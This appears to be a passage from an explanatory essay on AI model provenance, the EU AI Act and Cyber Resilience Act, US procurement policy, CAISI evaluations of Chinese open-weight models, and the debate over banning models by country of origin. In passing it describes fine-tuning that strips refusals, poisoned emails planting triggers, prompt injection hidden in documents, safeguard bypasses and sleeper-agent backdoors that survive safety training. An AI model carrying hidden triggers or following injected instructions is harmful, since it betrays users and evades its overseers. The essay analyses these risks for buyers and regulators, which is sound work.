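Providers of models with an open licence and public weights don't have to write either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still provide the public summary and a copyright policy. The exemption is odd because it covers the records that buyers are least able to replace. Buyers can test a model whose weights are public, but they can't work out from the weights how its maker trained it.

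For *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and whoever supplies its components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A recruitment company that built such a system with the email adapter would therefore have to meet every requirement for it, even though the stranger who posted the adapter would not have to provide any of this.

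The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test the systems' performance against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose, and to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Providers must also take suitable measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. The Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold, so each provider must choose its own, justify it and meet it.

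The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

These requirements would hardly affect the kitchen-appliance firm. Sorting customer emails is not a high-risk use under the Act, so the firm can decide how much evidence it wants about the adapter.

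### Who counts as a model's provider?

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The new provider has to document only the modification.

A common estimate is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. Suppose a base model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

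6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. If the stranger's 60,000 emails average 300 tokens and the training went through them three times, it covered 54 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (54 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations

The threshold is about 93,000 times higher. To reach it, the stranger would have needed 5 trillion tokens, or nearly 17 billion emails. When a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³, still about 13,000 times what the adapter used.

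Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training on the ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would fall far below the threshold, as would training the rank-1 adapter that caused emergent misalignment or training on the 200 doctored emails that could plant a trigger.

The Commission has reasonable grounds for basing its rule on computation. Tens of thousands of people publish small modifications, and making each of them a provider would produce a great deal of paperwork that would go largely unread. Computation is also easy to estimate in advance, whereas a rule based on behaviour would require testing each modification to find out whether the rule applied. The Act also has a second rule that does depend on behaviour. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, however little computation they used, if the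 change was not part of the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An adapter that made a recruitment system reject more women could qualify. Outside high-risk uses, however, a tiny adapter can undo a model's safety training without giving anyone a new duty to document the change.

The threshold can also make a company the provider of a model it built on another company's. If Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 really accounted for only a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, then Cursor's own training used three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. Under the guidelines, Cursor would be the provider of a new model.

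### Components inside products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from phone apps to internet-connected ovens. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones, don't compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory notes suggest checking whether a component has the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), whether it gets regular security updates, and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it. They also suggest further security tests. Manufacturers can choose among these forms of provenance and performance evidence according to the risk.

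Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other duties, which start on 11 December 2027, include a bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. If the appliance firm sold an oven with a voice assistant built on Composer 2, a list that met this minimum could name Composer 2 and leave out Kimi.

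It is also unclear how far the Act covers weights. It defines software as computer code, so a lawyer could argue that a file of learned numbers is data instead. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the finished oven must be secure either way. But the Act is about cyber-security, so while a planted trigger that unlocked the oven's controls would be a security problem, bad advice from its assistant about food poisoning probably would not.

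### American purchasing rules

Until January 2026, US federal agencies had to obtain a standard form in which software producers attested to their own secure development practices, including keeping provenance records for third-party components. The Office of Management and Budget then withdrew the requirement, criticising "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head responsible for assuring the security of what runs on the agency's network.

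Each agency can now set requirements to suit its own risks, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB rescinds the common form secure software attestation requirement* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that agencies may still ask for the old form or for a bill of materials, and the new policy also encourages bills of materials for hardware. The form was weak evidence because suppliers filled it in themselves and nobody routinely checked the answers, but it did put false answers on record, which could expose suppliers to legal penalties. Agencies can now ask for better evidence than the form, or for none at all.

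The most important proposal for AI components is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. iQuasar's *GSA Proposes "American AI" Clause for All Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes the draft as allowing only such systems in work under GSA's main purchasing programme and requiring contractors to disclose all the AI they used. Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a substantially revised version on 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new title refers to safeguarding data in large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains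 that the revised clause would impose obligations on contractors that process government data with such models, if GSA makes it final.

Official work on bills of materials for AI has so far produced only voluntary guidance. Since 2025, the cyber-security agencies of the G7 countries have been discussing what such a list should contain. Erfan and colleagues found that most of the entries a buyer would want are empty on Hugging Face, a problem that a mandate would have to address.

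### What the government's evaluators measure

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests models itself. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, using the 8-bit version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in the setup.

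The evaluation covered four subjects:

- **General capability.** GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
- **Cyber capability.** On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.
- **Resistance to hijacking.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to handle. It picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model did better.
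- **Safeguards.** The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

The results show the value of an independent tester with private questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a coding test that CAISI had written and never published, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a well-known public coding test and by 19 on the private one. A wider gap on the private test is what one would expect if public questions had leaked into training data, although the two tests also measure different skills.

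CAISI warns that hosted copies of the model may behave differently. Scores on the mathematics tests were also 5% to 10% lower when the prompt left out an answer format that Z.ai recommends. A buyer can therefore apply CAISI's results only to the same files in a similar setup.

Other CAISI evaluations have a similar scope. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. NIST reports that an earlier evaluation found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, about as heavily as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

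These evaluations mainly address a government's questions, such as how close Chinese companies are to American ones and how much a model could help a criminal. The hijacking and censorship results are more useful to a company choosing a component. CAISI compares models with each other and doesn't pass or fail them, and the GLM-5.2 evaluation didn't check for planted triggers. An agreement between CAISI and GSA may bring the government's questions closer to a company's, since NIST says the agreement supports evaluation during federal procurement.

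### Should the country of origin decide?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, so even the main supporters of an origin rule see a role for testing.

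The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model could be harder to find than a radio mast, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

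The chairs' best argument is their finding that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The research on backdoors supports this, since a state-backed developer could check its model against public scanners before releasing it. When a buyer suspects a maker and can't test for the thing it fears, avoiding that maker is a sensible precaution. The American rules on buying chips for weapons follow similar logic.

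Some of the committee's other points don't support a rule for buyers. The committee describes attacks on South Korean banks by someone using a DeepSeek model, and the hacking ability of Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. However, criminals will be able to download GLM-5.3 whether or not a federal contractor may use it to summarise documents.

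Supporters of evaluating each model can point out that a national label groups very different products together. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open models CAISI tested, some of them also Chinese. Evaluation can also find specific faults, such as censorship, which a buyer can then avoid or try to correct. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb said the few Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers. These arrangements deal well with the fear that data will leak to China.

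A planted trigger is harder to deal with. Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, told Reuters that risks remain even when companies run the models themselves. The sleeper-agent experiments support that view, since ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove backdoors. Supporters of evaluation can reasonably reply that a clean scan can't clear an American model either, because outsiders could poison the training data of a model from any country. An origin rule therefore rests on a judgement about the maker's motives. A government may have intelligence to support that judgement, and part of the committee's report is classified, but an ordinary company mostly has to guess.

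The two positions are easier to reconcile for particular jobs. If one hidden trigger could shut down a power grid, excluding makers who might have a motive to plant one is worth some loss of quality. For the email firm, whose software accepts only five queue names, a test on recent mail and a human check on safety complaints would protect customers better than a rule about the maker's nationality.

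### Labels and lineage

An origin rule also has to define what makes a model Chinese. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* that Cisco's researchers found country labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies and inherited behaviour. A rule based on the publisher's name would have allowed Composer 2, because Cursor is American, while one based on lineage would have caught it only after its internal name leaked. European regulators using the one-third threshold might treat the same model as Cursor's own.

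Training on another model's answers makes it harder to decide which country a model comes from. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. If learning from a model's answers counts as descent, some Chinese models are partly American, and an American model trained on Qwen's answers is partly Chinese. Counting only copied weights gives a clearer rule but leaves out traits that pass through data. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that copied weights should matter more, since hidden traits passed most readily between models with the same base.

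Supporters of an origin rule can fairly reply that hidden lineage is a reason to demand better records, which is presumably why the chairs ask for a bill of materials and a sourcing standard alongside the ban. But suppliers write those records, and lineage tests may miss a parent model that they have tried to hide. A ban would therefore fall most heavily on companies that report their models' parents honestly, unless contractors faced serious penalties for false records.

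The administration has considered a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Officials had not restricted the Chinese developers. Some departments have banned models such as DeepSeek, as Slashdot notes, but American companies remain free to use them. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Disclosure would give customers a choice without forcing anyone to replace a working model, but a company can disclose only what it knows about a model's lineage.

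### Guidance without pass marks

Official guidance tends to recommend both provenance checks and performance testing, and to let the reader decide what standard to apply. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) advises organisations to get models and data from reputable suppliers, verify checksums and signatures, test before use and keep comparing a live model's results with expected ones. It explains that a checksum can't reveal changes made before the supplier published the file. It also suggests that users could rebuild a model from its components and verify the result with a checksum. This won't normally work for training, because repeated runs give different weights.

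The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is closer to the rules for military chips. It says developers should publish hashes of the components they release. An organisation that chooses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice, assess the risk and add controls. It should also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use, which guards against a mismatch between tested and downloaded weights, as in the Llama 4 case. The code sets no minimum score.

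Among industry bodies, the security group OWASP recommends vetting suppliers, checking signatures and testing models for the intended use, also without a required score. MLCommons, the group behind the Croissant format, comes closest to setting a pass mark with its AILuminate benchmark, which grades chatbots on how often they respond badly to hazardous prompts. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of answers may break the benchmark's rules, which means at most 11 bad answers to its 12,000 hidden prompts. A buyer could write this grade into a contract, but it doesn't measure how well a model sorts the email firm's messages about refunds and faults. No outside body could sensibly choose the firm's 95% figure for it, because the right figure depends on how many emails its staff can re-sort by hand and what happens to a customer whose complaint is misrouted.
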